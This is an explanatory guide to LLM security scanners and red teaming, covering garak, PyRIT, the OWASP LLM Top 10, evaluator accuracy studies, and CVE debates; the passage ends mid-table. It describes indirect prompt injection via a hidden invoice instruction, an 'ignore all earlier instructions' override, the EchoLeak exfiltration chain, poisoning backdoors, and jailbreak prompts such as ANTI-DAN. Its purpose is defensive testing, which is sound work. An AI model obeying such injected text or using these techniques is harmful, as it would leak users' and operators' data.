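# Choosing automated security testing tools for large language models

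## The parts of a language-model system and the tools that test them

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies use such models to answer questions, summarise documents, write code and operate other software. A scanner is a tool that automatically attacks a model or the application around it, which is called the target. It sends the target many hostile inputs, checks after each answer whether the attack worked, and reports the results. The wider practice is called red teaming. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes it as the use of adversarial test cases to find unsafe, insecure or policy-violating behaviour before deployment.

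Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares ten open-source tools and six commercial platforms, using published facts about each tool. The site ran no tests of its own. The comparison names no overall winner because the choice depends on what the buyer is testing and who will run the test.

### A company assistant and its parts

Suppose a company runs an assistant for its own staff, which is a fairly common case. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) starts from a similar example, in which an internal chatbot answers questions, summarises documents and helps new hires, and the security team then asks whether anyone has tried to break it.

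The assistant is built around an open-weight model, which is a model whose developer publishes the weights for others to download. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts to store what the model learns. The company then adjusted them slightly by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, in this case several years of answered help-desk tickets. The rest of the assistant is ordinary software and text.

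Suppose an employee asks a company's chatbot how many days of leave they can carry into next year. The serving software, which loads the model's weights and handles network requests, checks the employee's login. A filter screens the question for signs of abuse. A search component then finds a few passages about leave in the company's wiki and shared drive. This step is called retrieval, and systems that use it are called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems. The serving software joins the passages and the question to the system prompt, a standing text in which the company tells the model what it is for and what to avoid, such as discussing other people's salaries. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text. It writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, usually with some randomness in each choice, so the same question can produce different answers. A second filter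 checks the answer before the employee sees it.

The assistant can also call tools that search the staff directory, open help-desk tickets and send e-mail. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The serving software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads. A model that calls tools and acts over several steps is an agent. If an employee asks the assistant to tell payroll about a wrong payslip, it looks up the payroll team, reads the result, writes the message and sends it.

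Jailbreaks and prompt injection are two common kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. For example, an employee might obtain a working password-stealing program by asking for it as a scene in a novel. Prompt injection is text from a user or an outside document that the model follows as if the operator had written it. The employee can do this directly by typing an order to ignore all earlier instructions. In the indirect form, a supplier might send a PDF invoice containing a line, in white letters on a white background, that orders the reader to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. When an employee who hasn't seen the line asks for a summary of the invoice, the model receives it in the same stretch of text as the system prompt. Software can put markers around the invoice to label it as material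 to summarize, but the model respects such markers only because it has learned to, and it may fail to. *AI security testing*, from OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes guidance on software security, notes that the attacker in the indirect case is typically someone other than the person using the system.

The ways a tester can attack the assistant depend on the access level, which is how much of the system the tester can see. With black-box access, the tester types into the chat window or sends requests to the same interface, and sees only the answers. Grey-box access adds some internals: the system prompt, the passages that retrieval picked, or the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access includes the weights, which makes gradient-based attacks possible. These attacks calculate how each small change to a prompt would shift the model's output, and use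 that to search for a string of characters that breaks its refusals. The company in the example has all three levels because it downloaded the model. If it had rented a model over the internet, the provider would have kept the weights.

### What conventional security tools reach

Software security had automated tools long before language models. Static code analysis reads source code without running it and flags dangerous patterns, such as a database query that a program builds directly from user input. Dynamic testing attacks a running application from outside by sending requests to its forms and interfaces and checking the responses for signs of a vulnerability. A dependency scanner lists the third-party libraries in an application and compares their versions with public records of known flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of malformed or random inputs and monitors it for crashes.

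All four apply to the company assistant. The component that opens PDFs can crash or run hostile code, like any other parser, and OWASP counts it, the search interface and the database behind retrieval as ordinary attack surface. OWASP also recommends two tests that bypass the model. In one, the tester sends forged tool requests straight to the layer that should authorise them, because injection can override a rule that exists only in the system prompt. In the other, the tester queries the search index under different employees' credentials. The system fails if the index returns a passage from the salary file to a junior employee's session, even if the model then declines to quote it.

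These tools cannot detect the assistant's readiness to follow instructions in the invoice. That behaviour comes from the model's weights, not from a faulty line of code, and nobody can yet predict from those billions of numbers how a model will respond to a given text. Testers have to send the text and look at the answer. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares the tool to two long-established network security tools, nmap (which probes a network for open ports) and Metasploit (a collection of ready-made attacks). The comparison fairly describes how most of the newer tools work.

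### The families of tools

Prompt scanners come with many built-in attacks and need little setup. The best-known open-source example is *garak*, maintained by NVIDIA and outside contributors. Its attack modules are called probes. One hides instructions in unusual text encodings, another tries to make the model repeat its training data, and a third asks for code and checks whether the answer relies on software packages that do not exist (an attacker could publish malware under the invented name). Garak runs every probe unless the user selects specific ones.

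Attack frameworks let testers script their own attack campaigns. *PyRIT*, developed by Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside contributors, provides components that testers combine in Python, including attacks that run over many turns of conversation. It can reach a complete application over the web or by operating a browser, so a tester can attack the company assistant through the same page the staff use. It now also has a command-line scanner and a graphical interface.

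A third family of tools is for developers, who want to run tests each time they change the system. Promptfoo is a command-line tool and library for evaluating and red-teaming applications; it now belongs to OpenAI and remains open source. Giskard is a Python library for writing test scenarios. Each scenario contains one or more exchanges with the assistant, along with checks that every reply must pass. A scenario for the company assistant might ask for a colleague's salary in three ways and check that no reply contains a figure. Giskard can also attack the assistant automatically.

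Agent benchmarks supply an environment for the agent to work in as well as the attacks. In *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from ETH Zurich and the firm Invariant Labs, an agent does office work with tools, and some of the data those tools return contains injected instructions. It has 97 realistic tasks, such as managing an e-mail client, and users can run a chosen attack against a chosen defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a more general framework for building evaluations of any sort, with parts for tool use, long dialogues and grading by a model. The institute's staff and contributors also offer more than 200 ready-made evaluations for it. *agentdojo inspect*, listed in the US government's data catalogue, combines the two and adds tasks on mass data theft and on attacks that run code on the agent's machine.

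Two more types of tool test the weights. Model-file scanners check a downloaded model before anyone loads it, because some file formats, notoriously Python's pickle, can contain code that runs on loading. For the company in the example, this check comes first. Privacy auditors measure how much of its training data a model has memorised, which matters here because the help-desk tickets used in fine-tuning contain names and complaints.

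The families overlap more each year, and a product's label is a weak guide to what it does. Version numbers go out of date even faster. The table below lists the PyRIT release shown on Microsoft's package page in early December 2026. The other version numbers come from Agent Security Index, which collected them from GitHub on 9 November, when it still listed PyRIT 1.1.0.

| Tool | Maintainer | Main use | Release |
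|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA and contributors | Broad scan with ready-made attacks | 0.17.1 (October 2026) |
| PyRIT | Microsoft AI Red Team and contributors | Scripted and multi-turn attacks | 1.2.1 (on the package page in December 2026) |
| Promptfoo | Promptfoo, part of OpenAI | Tests at every release | 0.125.1 (October 2026) |
| Giskard | Giskard | Tests at every release | Version 3, in separate packages; giskard-agents at 1.0.6 (October 2026) |
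| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | Prompt injection against agents | 0.1.35 (October 2025) |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | General evaluations | 0.3.288 (November 2026) |

### One scanner run, step by step

Most scanners use a test suite made of pairs, each with an attacker that supplies prompts and an evaluator that decides whether they succeeded. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) examined garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval and found this design in all four. A run of garak against the company assistant shows how the pairs work.

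1. The tester points garak at the target. A component called a generator handles the login and the connection, and from then on the assistant is simply something that takes a prompt and returns text. OWASP advises connecting to the full application instead of the bare model, so that the filters take part in the test as they would in real use.

2. The tester picks a probe, say the one for encodings. It takes a phrase that the assistant should not produce, writes it in Base64 (a way of spelling any data with ordinary letters and digits) and asks the assistant to decode it. A filter that searches for the phrase in plain letters will miss it.

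3. garak sends each prompt several times, because answers vary. The number is a setting, as NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak* explains, and so is the score above which an answer counts as a hit.

4. A detector examines each answer for one particular kind of failure. Here it searches for the decoded phrase.

5. garak counts the hits and works out an attack success rate. Say the probe has 20 prompts and the assistant answers each five times, which makes 100 answers. If the detector flags 12 of them, the rate is 12% of attempts. If all 12 came from the same four prompts, it is also 20% of prompts. Both figures are correct, and a report that prints one of them has to make clear which.

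6. garak writes three files, which garak's *Reporting* describes: a log of every attempt, a shorter log of the successful ones, and a summary page for people. The summary grades each result from 1 (worst) to 5, both on an absolute scale and relative to other models that garak's developers have recently tested. When it combines grades it keeps the lowest, so a bad failure does not disappear into an average.

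The full log is the most useful of the three files because it contains the assistant's answers, so anyone who doubts a label can check it. The term "evaluator" has two meanings. garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* uses "detector" for the part that judges an answer and "evaluator" for the part that then turns those judgements into passes and failures. But most of the research literature uses "evaluator" (or "judge" or "scorer") for the part that judges the answer.

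### Fixed and model-written attacks, rules and model judges

The encoding probe uses a fixed list of prompts. In the other main design, a second language model, called the attacker, writes the prompts. Brokman and colleagues classify attacks by when their prompts are written. An attack is fixed if its prompts existed before the run, even if a model helped write them, and model-written if its prompts are generated during the run.

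Models can write attacks tailored to the target. The Giskard version that Brokman and colleagues examined took a description of the target, used one model to write requirements for it, and used another to write prompts meant to violate them. If the description said that the company assistant handles leave and payslips, the prompts could ask about payslips. An adaptive attack goes further, because the attacker revises it in response to the target's answers or defences. PyRIT's multi-turn attack works this way. In Brokman and colleagues' example, the goal is to obtain a program that secretly records keystrokes. The attacker model makes a request, the target answers, and a third model judges whether the goal has been reached. If it has not, the attacker tries again, taking the refusal into account. The loop ends when the attack succeeds or reaches a preset limit.

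Fixed lists of attacks are cheap to run, and a tester can run the identical list before and after a change to the system. Their weakness is that they are public, so a developer can train a model to refuse those exact prompts and little else. In tests by Brokman and colleagues on four models from 2024, scanners that relied on fixed attacks reported higher success rates than those that used model-written attacks. This is weak evidence about which approach is stronger, because each scanner judged whether its own attacks had succeeded, and the scanners also used different kinds of attack. The products have also changed since then. Giskard (2026) rewrote its library from scratch in April, and garak, then mostly a collection of fixed prompts, now includes a probe in which a model examines each tool an agent can call, devises an attack on it and carries out the attack in conversation.

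Evaluators divide similarly into rule-based and model-based types. A rule-based evaluator applies a prewritten test, often a search for certain words. Some use more elaborate rules, such as CyberSecEval, which runs static analysis on model-written code using rules from Meta's security specialists. A model-based evaluator is another language model instructed to judge the answer. It can return a yes or no, a grade or a score, often with a written reason. Both types make mistakes. Rules are fast and give the same verdict every time, but they suit only failures that leave a recognisable trace in the text. A model can judge whether a paragraph of advice is really harmful, but each answer costs money to judge and the verdicts vary somewhat.

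The best evidence of a successful attack on an agent may lie outside its answer. The company assistant might produce an ordinary summary of the poisoned invoice and also send the ten messages. OWASP therefore recommends looking for such effects downstream, which for this attack means checking the outbox.

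## What counts as a vulnerability in a language model

In conventional software, a vulnerability is a defect at a known place in the code that makes the program violate its specification. Anyone who repeats the discoverer's steps sees the same failure. Two public catalogues cover such defects. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each flaw a number, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts flaws into types. The maintainer's patch removes the flaw from every copy that receives it.

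The official definition is broader than the conventional picture. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which bind the organisations that assign CVE numbers, define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. It does not require a faulty line of code, so it could in principle cover a model's learned behaviour.

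Flaws in a language model are hard to count because nobody can point to the weights that make, for example, a company assistant obey instructions in an invoice. Under the CVE rules, numbering authorities should consider whether each flaw could be fixed on its own when they decide how many there are. Suppose a scanner finds 40 prompts that get the assistant to reveal a salary. Further training might stop all 40 or only 31, and nobody can predict which. A report of "40 vulnerabilities" from this scanner therefore means much less than the same number from a static code analyser.

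NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model under attack is still working as designed, because it applies its trained weights to the input. That is true if the specification is just the model's mathematics. But a company that deploys an assistant also expects, for example, that outsiders can't use it to read internal mail, and the CVE definition refers to products and their security policies. An assistant can therefore violate a specification if its operator has decided what it must never do.

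Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The CVE rules exclude behaviour with no security impact. They also generally exclude bypasses of inherently imperfect detection or mitigation techniques, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The rules don't mention refusal training, but it fits the description of an imperfect mitigation fairly well. Both exclusions would probably apply to a jailbreak that produces an insulting poem, although the operator may still want to know about it.

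A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a finding about it is the rate at which a failure occurs under stated conditions. One transcript of the failure shows only that this rate is above zero.

NVIDIA sensibly proposes that a flaw should get a number in the CVE catalogue only if the number would help users find and fix a problem in a particular model. For most jailbreaks, a number would only restate that all models are open to that class of attack. CVE Board minutes record a similar view from the programme's AI working group, which holds that most issues arise in applications of models and has drafted a playbook on when to assign numbers.

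Developers can try to patch a vulnerability in a language model by retraining the model, rewording the system prompt or adding a filter. Any of these may lower an attack's success rate, but none gives as much assurance as correcting a faulty line of code in conventional software, because an attacker can reword the request and no test can try every wording.

For choosing a scanner, a workable definition of a vulnerability is behaviour that breaks the operator's stated policy and that an attacker with a given level of access can cause at a measurable rate in a given configuration. This definition requires a policy but doesn't require tracing the behaviour to a line of code. The tool must therefore let the buyer write the policy it tests against. It must also record the model version, system prompt, filters and connected tools with every finding, since changing any of them can change the result.

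### The OWASP list, sorted by what conventional tools can find

The best-known list of risks in this field is the Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026. Practitioners vote on the ranking, and for this edition OWASP also checked the vote against incident data for the first time. Invicti, which sells web security scanners, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

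Prompt injection came first in the vote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but a shortage of attackers would produce the same low count. The databases probably also contribute, because they mostly hold flaws in named products, and if numbering authorities reason as NVIDIA does, many prompt injections never get an entry.

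The table below follows the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP does not group its entries by testing method, so the last column comes from comparing each entry's scope with what static analysis, dynamic testing, dependency scanning and fuzzing can cover.

| Entry | Scope | Can conventional tools find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including instructions in images or audio | No |
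| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaching someone through an unauthorised channel | In part: faulty access controls, but not what the model has memorised |
| 3. Excessive agency | Damaging actions by a model with too many functions, permissions or too much autonomy | In part: the permissions, but not how the model uses them |
| 4. Supply chain | Untrustworthy components and files | Yes, for known flaws and for code in files |
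| 5. Data and model poisoning | Corrupted training or fine-tuning | No |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Requests that cost the operator far more than the attacker | In part: missing quotas, but not the prompts that cost most |
| 7. Misinformation | Wrong but credible output that influences a decision or action | No |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Disclosure of system prompts, tool descriptions or other text that users should not see | In part: passwords in the prompt, but not whether the model will repeat it |
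| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attacks on the index behind retrieval | In part: open access to the index, but not passages written to mislead |
| 10. Improper output handling | Software that trusts the model's output and displays or runs it unchecked | Yes, mostly |

Half the entries fall in the middle group, and for some of them the conventional part matters more. OWASP advises designers to assume that hidden context is discoverable and to keep secrets out of it. For the company assistant, an ordinary search of the system prompt for credentials is therefore more useful than many attempts to make the model reveal the prompt. The company should remove any password the search finds, whether or not the model has ever revealed it.

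For unbounded consumption, the CVE rules exclude brute-force flooding but allow a CVE number for a failure to implement common defences against it. A load test can find a missing quota, but finding a short question that makes a reasoning model run for minutes requires querying the model itself.

Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it ranks near the top in recorded incidents, the largest such gap for any category. A false answer matters more when software acts on it. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. Such a case may involve no attacker and no defective code, so conventional security tools have nothing to detect.

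### EchoLeak: a prompt injection with a CVE number

Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, which suggests that such attacks can belong in the CVE catalogue. Reddy and Gujral (2025) analyse the flaw in *EchoLeak*, using the public disclosure by Aim Labs, the research group that found it in January 2025.

The attacker only had to send an e-mail to an employee, who never clicked on anything. The e-mail's instructions read like a request to a human colleague, so Microsoft's injection classifier did not flag them. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, retrieval placed the e-mail in the model's input beside internal documents. Copilot followed the instructions and wrote sensitive data into a web address in its answer. An output filter removed ordinary links but missed a less common link format. Because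 the address belonged to an image, the chat window tried to load it automatically. The browser's rules blocked unknown sites, so the attacker routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the rules allowed and that would fetch any address it received.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published the advisory in June. It reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its type. It worked against a production service, but the known attack is a demonstration by researchers with no known victims.

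The conventional catalogue form fits this flaw badly. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record with later additions, lists the affected version as a dash because Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers, so a dependency scanner has no version to compare. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed the flaw in August 2025 as command injection (CWE-77), but the record now gives the broader class of injection (CWE-74). Both classes concern special elements that a program failed to neutralise, such as quotation marks in a database query. A politely worded e-mail contains no such elements, and Reddy and Gujral note that free-form language can't be validated against a schema as structured input can.

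Even the flaw's severity depends on where one draws the boundary of the vulnerable component. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, judging that the damage spread beyond that component and that there was some harm to integrity. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database assumed neither and scored it 7.5.

Several steps in the attack were ordinary web flaws. Reddy and Gujral map the Teams step to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to make a request on their behalf, and a dynamic test could have found it. A fuzzer that tried every valid way of writing a link could have exposed the gap in the output filter. Under the CVE rules, that gap looks like a specific implementation flaw, while evading the injection classifier looks like the bypass of an imperfect detector. But no conventional tool would have shown that Copilot copies internal data into a link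 when a stranger's e-mail contains instructions to do so. Closing the Teams route stops this attack but doesn't change that behaviour, so an attacker could exploit it again through another route.

Public records of vulnerabilities in hosted assistants give little detail from which to build a test, even though a scanner vendor may advertise coverage of known AI vulnerabilities. Microsoft describes EchoLeak in a single sentence. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes a later information disclosure flaw in Copilot just as briefly and doesn't make clear whether it involved prompt injection.

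### Flaws in serving software and code in model files

A flaw in serving or orchestration software is the easiest case. Suppose the program that runs the company's model accepts data objects through a network port and unpacks them in a way that can execute code. An attacker who reaches that port controls the machine, and with it the model, the prompts and the stored credentials. This flaw fits the conventional notion of a vulnerability in every respect: it can be traced to a line of code, the exploit works each time, the affected versions can be listed and the maintainer can issue a patch. A dependency scanner will find the flaw once someone has published it. A scanner that only sends prompts through the chat page, such as garak, may never reach the port, so a clean report from it is not evidence that the flaw is absent.

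Malicious code in a model file is a closely related problem. NVIDIA describes two ways to deliver it, through pickle files and through custom layers that run code whenever the model computes an answer. NVIDIA blames the file format and the framework, because converting the weights to a safe format removes the risk.

A file scanner can catch malicious code in a model file because the code must be in a form the loading program can execute. A pickle file is in effect a short program that names the functions to call. The scanner can list those names without running anything and raise an alarm if one of the functions opens a network connection or starts a command shell, since loading weights requires neither. It will miss a dangerous call that isn't on its list of known signs. A company that accepts only formats that store numbers and no instructions depends much less on that list.

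### A trigger in the weights

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, usually a particular phrase, and then does something its owner does not want. An attacker creates the backdoor by poisoning, which means secretly adding prepared documents to the training data.

Researchers used to measure the effort needed to poison a model as a percentage of its training data. This made large models look safe, since even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is more than most attackers could supply. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). In their main experiment, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents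 into the training data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made no clear difference. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016% of the training data. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. They treated a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a sign of visibly damaged text, and saw rises above 200 at the end of training.

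The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, with a more dangerous behaviour. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. Without the trigger, the model refused as usual, and it scored about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned without the poisoned examples.

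That result matters for the company assistant, which is fine-tuned on old help-desk tickets. Someone who could only open tickets would control the questions but not the answers, so the more likely attacker is someone who writes the answers, such as an outside contractor. Souly and colleagues mention contractors as a possible route but say that its feasibility has been studied less than the poisoning of public web pages.

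One large gap is that the team did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the further training that developers normally do before release to make a model helpful and safe. In a separate experiment, in which the trigger switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The team describes earlier studies of survival as inconclusive. It also did not try to implant complex behaviour, such as an agent that steals files only in certain circumstances. The 250-document result is therefore firm for simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it is only a warning about the much larger models that companies now rent.

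A file scanner can't detect this poisoning. The poisoned file contains only weights, laid out as they are in a clean model, so the scanner correctly reports no malicious code. A cryptographic signature shows only that nobody has altered the file since the publisher signed it, so it can't reveal poisoning that happened earlier.

A prompt scanner has a different problem because it must send the trigger to see the behaviour. If the trigger is three words in a row from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a full search at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 4,000 years. An adaptive attack needs some sign that its prompts are getting closer to the trigger, but it may not get one. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the trigger, the fine-tuned model nearly always behaved normally.

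Anyone with access to a model's weights can look for traces of a backdoor inside the model as well as test it with prompts. Souly and colleagues call for more research into defences, including backdoor detection and elicitation, and filtering data before training. A buyer should ask any vendor who claims to detect backdoors which behaviours and model sizes the vendor tested, how many poisoned models the tool missed and how many clean ones it flagged.

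The CVE rules allow a CVE number to be assigned to a product that someone has modified to make it malicious. NVIDIA thinks CVEs should almost never be assigned to models, but it makes an exception for deliberate backdoors, because users can identify a particular set of poisoned weights and stop using it.

### Whether conventional tools are enough

EchoLeak leaked data through a link filter and an open relay, and the serving flaw was plain bad code. From cases like these one can build a serious argument that a company needs no special scanner:

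1. A model only produces text. Damage happens when other software sends, displays or executes that text.
2. That software, and the permissions it runs with, are ordinary code and settings that ordinary tools can test.
3. If they are sound, a fooled model can't do anything that matters.

People who defend these systems support much of this. NVIDIA compares a model to the database in an SQL injection attack, where the database works correctly and the fault lies with the application that passed it a hostile query. Invicti quotes this advice from the 2026 list: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Steve Wilson, the list's founder, says in the OWASP (2026) announcement that security must be designed on the assumption that AI will sometimes fail, with enforceable controls on what it can reach and do. None of them concludes that attacking the model is pointless, and NVIDIA maintains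 garak, a tool for doing so.

The first premise is false for some of the harms on the list. A wrong answer about a medicine does harm when a person reads it. A model that memorised a customer's complaint in fine-tuning leaks it by repeating it in its output.

The second premise is weaker than the comparison with databases suggests. Programmers can stop SQL injection because databases accept commands and data separately, whereas a language model receives both in one stretch of text. NVIDIA proposes that the application detect or limit hostile queries, but a detector of hostile language is usually another learned model with its own error rate. EchoLeak got past one such detector, and testers can find out how well a detector works only by attacking it.

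The third premise holds where the designers can withhold a dangerous permission altogether, but often they can't. The company assistant has to read invoices from outsiders and send e-mail. When it follows instructions in a poisoned invoice and forwards ten messages, the mail server accepts them because they come from a logged-in employee's assistant, which has permission to send mail. Requiring a person to approve each outgoing message would help, but it would be less convenient. Without that rule, whether the messages leave depends on the model's behaviour, which an access-control test can't measure.

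The argument is still right about priorities. A missing permission stops every wording of an attack, including those no scanner has tried, whereas a better-trained model stops only some. For the company assistant, these conventional checks remain necessary whichever language-model scanner it buys:

- a dependency scan of the serving software, the retrieval database and the libraries around them, repeated as new flaws become public
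- static analysis of the code that displays or executes the model's output, with attention to images and links that load by themselves
- dynamic tests of the tool interface and the search index under different employees' credentials, bypassing the model
- fuzzing of the components that open PDFs and other outside files
- a search for passwords and keys in system prompts and tool descriptions
- a scan of every downloaded model file before anyone loads it, a preference for formats that can't carry code, and a record of where the weights and the fine-tuning data came from

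## How a tool decides that an attack has succeeded

When a fuzzer crashes a program or a tester downloads a file that the server should have protected, the result itself proves that the attack succeeded. Some attacks on language models leave similar evidence, such as the forwarded messages in the company assistant's outbox. But most produce only text, so an evaluator has to decide whether that text amounts to a failure, and can decide wrongly.

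An attacker might ask an assistant for a password-stealing program by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. The assistant may refuse, or it may write a scene without any code, working code with a stern warning, or code that looks right but doesn't run. Which of these count as successful attacks depends on the company's policy. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, therefore separate the success criterion from the judge. The criterion is the verdict an expert would reach by applying the policy, and the judge is the procedure used in place of that expert. They note that studies seldom write the criterion down, and without one, nobody can say how accurate a judge is.

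An evaluator can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a failed attack that it marks as successful, and a false negative is a successful attack that it misses. A scanner with many false positives wastes the security team's time and makes the target look weaker than it is. False negatives are more dangerous because the report makes a vulnerable target look safe.

### Four scanners in late 2024

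Brokman and colleagues, at Fujitsu Research, measured these errors in their comparison of garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval. They used versions from the second half of 2024 (garak 0.9, Giskard 2.14, a development build of PyRIT 0.2), so their figures are now history and say little about the current products. They ran about 5,000 prompts against four models and recorded the success rate that each tool's own evaluator reported. The rates for jailbreaks were:

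| Tool | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 50.9% | 45% | 47% | 48.6% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 56.7% | 10% | 17.8% | 7.8% |

GPT-4o had a jailbreak rate of 7.8% or 55%, depending on the tool. How it compared with Command R also depended on the tool. Command R's jailbreak rate was about seven times GPT-4o's with Giskard, a third higher with garak, and very slightly lower with PyRIT.

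The table can't show how much of this comes from the evaluators, because each tool also sent its own prompts. To find out, the researchers labelled more than a thousand answers by hand and compared their labels with the tools' verdicts. Every tool made substantial errors. Garak did worst, with evaluators that misjudged up to 37% of successful attacks. The model-based evaluators in PyRIT and Giskard did better on average, but not in every case.

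Two of the misjudged answers show how differently rules and models fail. In the first, a garak prompt told the target to play ANTI-DAN, an absurdly cautious assistant that refuses even to explain how to bake a cake. The target took on the character and introduced itself with "ANTI-DAN here!", so the attack had succeeded on its own terms. But garak recorded a failure because its rule searched for the name followed by a colon, and the answer had no colon. Garak's current documentation still lists the name with its colon as the only string that this detector looks for.

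The second error came from PyRIT's evaluator model. The prompt asked the target to answer every question twice, once normally and once as a jailbroken model, and then asked how to hide one's tracks when visiting restricted websites. The target refused in the first half of its answer and gave the advice in the second. The evaluator's written explanation correctly described the second half as containing the advice, but the evaluator misapplied its instructions and classed the whole answer as a refusal because part of it was one.

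### The same answers, two evaluators

A fair test of evaluators has to give each one the same prompts and answers. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Scanners Lie*, using a much newer version of garak, 0.13.2. The team is also from Fujitsu and overlaps with the earlier one. It ran 25 of garak's attack categories, with up to 100 prompts each, against three targets: Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The team scanned each target three times, with the randomness of the answers set to the minimum. This produced about 23,000 prompt-answer pairs, by the paper's count.

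Two evaluators then labelled every pair. One was whatever garak uses by default for that category. Rules make up 82% of garak's built-in evaluators and models the other 18%. The second was Grok-4.1, a general-purpose model from xAI, with a general set of instructions for recognising a successful attack. For each category and target the team calculated a disagreement rate,

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{E_1(x_i, y_i) \neq E_2(x_i, y_i)\}$$

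where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is the target's answer to it, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two evaluators' verdicts. The bracketed term is 1 when the verdicts differ and 0 when they match, so $D$ is simply the share of answers on which the evaluators disagree. The team called a category unstable if $D$ was above 0.05.

By that standard, 22 of the 25 categories were unstable. In six of them, the evaluators disagreed on more than half of the answers. The lowest rate was 0.013, for a category called Continuation, and the highest was 0.97, for Misleading, whose prompts are designed to get the target to support false claims.

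$D$ measures how often two evaluators disagree about single answers. Their success rates can differ by at most $D$, and often differ by less. If one evaluator flags 20 answers out of 100 and the other flags a different 20, $D$ is 0.4 but both success rates are 20%. A high $D$ is therefore a reason to check a category, but it does not by itself measure how wrong the category's success rate is. The rate can also be wrong when $D$ is low, because both evaluators can make the same mistake.

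To find out which evaluator was right, the team used a third model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as a reference. It received the goal of the attack, the prompt and the answer, but not the other two verdicts, and had to work through a fixed series of checks before giving its own. Over the 22 unstable categories, garak's default evaluators agreed with the reference 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time. Two other models, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4, agreed 85% and 82% of the time. A majority vote of Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 agreed 88% of the time, slightly less than Grok-4.1 alone, because the two weaker evaluators could outvote it.

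The better evaluator was also cheap. The target's answers for one full scan cost a little under $15. Replacing the default evaluator in the few categories with the most to gain added $0.15 and raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9%. Replacing it in a further group of categories raised accuracy to 88.6% and brought the total added cost to $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 categories replaced. Replacing the default in every category cost $5.25 and gave slightly lower accuracy, 89.3%, because the default was better in some categories. Nearly half of the text the evaluator processed came from a single category with very long prompts. These are Azure's prices for one model, and a scan with more prompts would cost more, but this evidence suggests that cost is not a good reason to keep a weak evaluator.

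### Where rules win and where models win

The averages hide large differences between attacks. The table compares garak's default evaluator with the worst and best of the three models in six of the categories that Erez and colleagues tested.

| Attack category | Default evaluator | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading (support for false claims) | 2% | 94–98% |
| Malware generation | 21% | 86–96% |
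| Encoding (forbidden phrases in disguise) | 72% | 66–79% |
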